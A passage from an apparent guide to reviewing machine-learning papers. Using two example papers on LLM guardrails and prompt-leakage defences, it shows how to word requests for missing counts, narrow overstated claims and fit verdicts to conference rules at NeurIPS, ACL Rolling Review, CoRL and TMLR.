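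AdvGuard should get the third verdict. Its authors probably already have the counts needed to show which stage blocked each harmless query, whether the held-out tests share their harmless graphs, and which mix of queries produced each F1 score. They should also narrow the comparison with PromptKeeper. A test with long editing sessions would be valuable, but they could instead say that they have not measured false alarms in such sessions. If the counts show that the complete system blocks 18% of harmless queries in some conversations, the paper should get the fourth verdict instead, because they would have to adjust the first stage and repeat the tests.

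Guarded-V2X should get the fourth verdict, because narrowing its claim would still leave results that contradict each other. Dewangan and Msahli need to run every system on the same attacks and the same harmless messages, at thresholds fixed beforehand. If they have already done such a run, a full table of its counts could move the paper to the third verdict. They could also remove the experiments and publish the architecture as an untested design, but that would be a very different paper.

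### Wording the requests

NeurIPS (2026), in its handbook for authors and reviewers, recommends asking three to five questions that authors can act on. Reviewers should explain what any new experiment would answer, and NeurIPS encourages them to say what would raise or lower their score. ACL Rolling Review adds that an area chair, who oversees several reviews, should be able to understand a criticism without reading the full paper. The requests below are meant to meet all of these conditions.

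For data that the authors of AdvGuard already hold:

> "The first stage alone flags up to 18.3% of harmless queries, but the paper reports that the complete system flags at most 3.4%. For each harmless dataset, please give the number of queries tested and the number blocked at each stage. Please also give the total number of different harmless graphs in the four held-out tests. This needs no new experiment. If the counts confirm the reported rates, I will recommend acceptance."

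For a claim that AdvGuard's authors should narrow:

> "The paper says that AdvGuard leaks consistently less than other defences, but PromptKeeper matches or beats it in 24 of the 32 comparisons. Please say instead that AdvGuard's leakage is similar to PromptKeeper's and that AdvGuard does not need to see the system prompt or the replies. This change would fully resolve the concern."

For the experiment that Guarded-V2X needs:

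> "The paper reports that attacks on unprotected models succeed 0.6% of the time, but a later comparison implies about 35% on the same test. Could you run the unprotected model, the safety prompt, the simple output check and the full guardrail on the same attacks and harmless messages, and report the counts? This would show whether the guardrail reduces harm and by how much. If you have already done this, the existing counts are enough. Without them, the main claim has no reliable baseline, and I will still recommend rejection."

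In each of these requests, the reviewer quotes the conflicting figures so that the authors can easily point out any misreading. The reviewer does not accuse anyone of hiding a result.

### When the rules rule out new experiments

Conferences differ in what authors may do after the reviews arrive. At NeurIPS, authors cannot submit a revised paper during the response period. They may report new results in their replies, but the decision is still based on the original submission. The Conference on Robot Learning was stricter in 2025, when it told reviewers not to request additional experiments and told authors that they could ignore such requests (CoRL, 2025). CoRL's *New this year* (2026) does not repeat that instruction, but it still limits authors to one page of corrections and clarifications, with no update to the paper.

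Under rules like these, a reviewer can still ask for existing counts, because they clarify an experiment the paper already describes. The reviewer can also ask for a narrower claim and suggest the exact wording. At CoRL, authors can make that change in the final version of an accepted paper.

Reviewers who are barred from requesting experiments still don't have to accept an unsupported claim. If the main claim needs a test that the authors have not run, and the authors will not narrow the claim, the reviewer should recommend rejection and name the missing test so that the authors can run it before submitting elsewhere. Recommending rejection because a merely interesting experiment is missing would be unfair. NeurIPS similarly asks its area chairs to distinguish between a critical missing baseline and unreasonable requests for more experiments.

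A reviewer may also have to fit the four verdicts into a venue's categories. TMLR has three outcomes: accept, accept with minor revision, and reject. Minor revision suits a request to narrow a claim, and usually a request for a few counts from existing data. NeurIPS uses a six-point scale on which 2 means reject, for instance because of technical flaws or weak evaluation. Guarded-V2X would fit that description until it resolves its conflicting results.

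Page limits are a weaker excuse for missing numbers. NeurIPS allows nine pages of main text, not counting appendices, and the abstract needs only a few more words, such as "no false alarms among about 1,000 harmless graphs". Reviewers at NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review do not have to read appendices, so the main text should list the numbers reported in them.

When authors can revise and resubmit, the first review should raise every issue. ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers who see a paper again not to raise new issues, unless the revision has produced contradictory or questionable results. A reviewer who asks only for AdvGuard's missing counts in the first round should not demand the editing-session test in the second.
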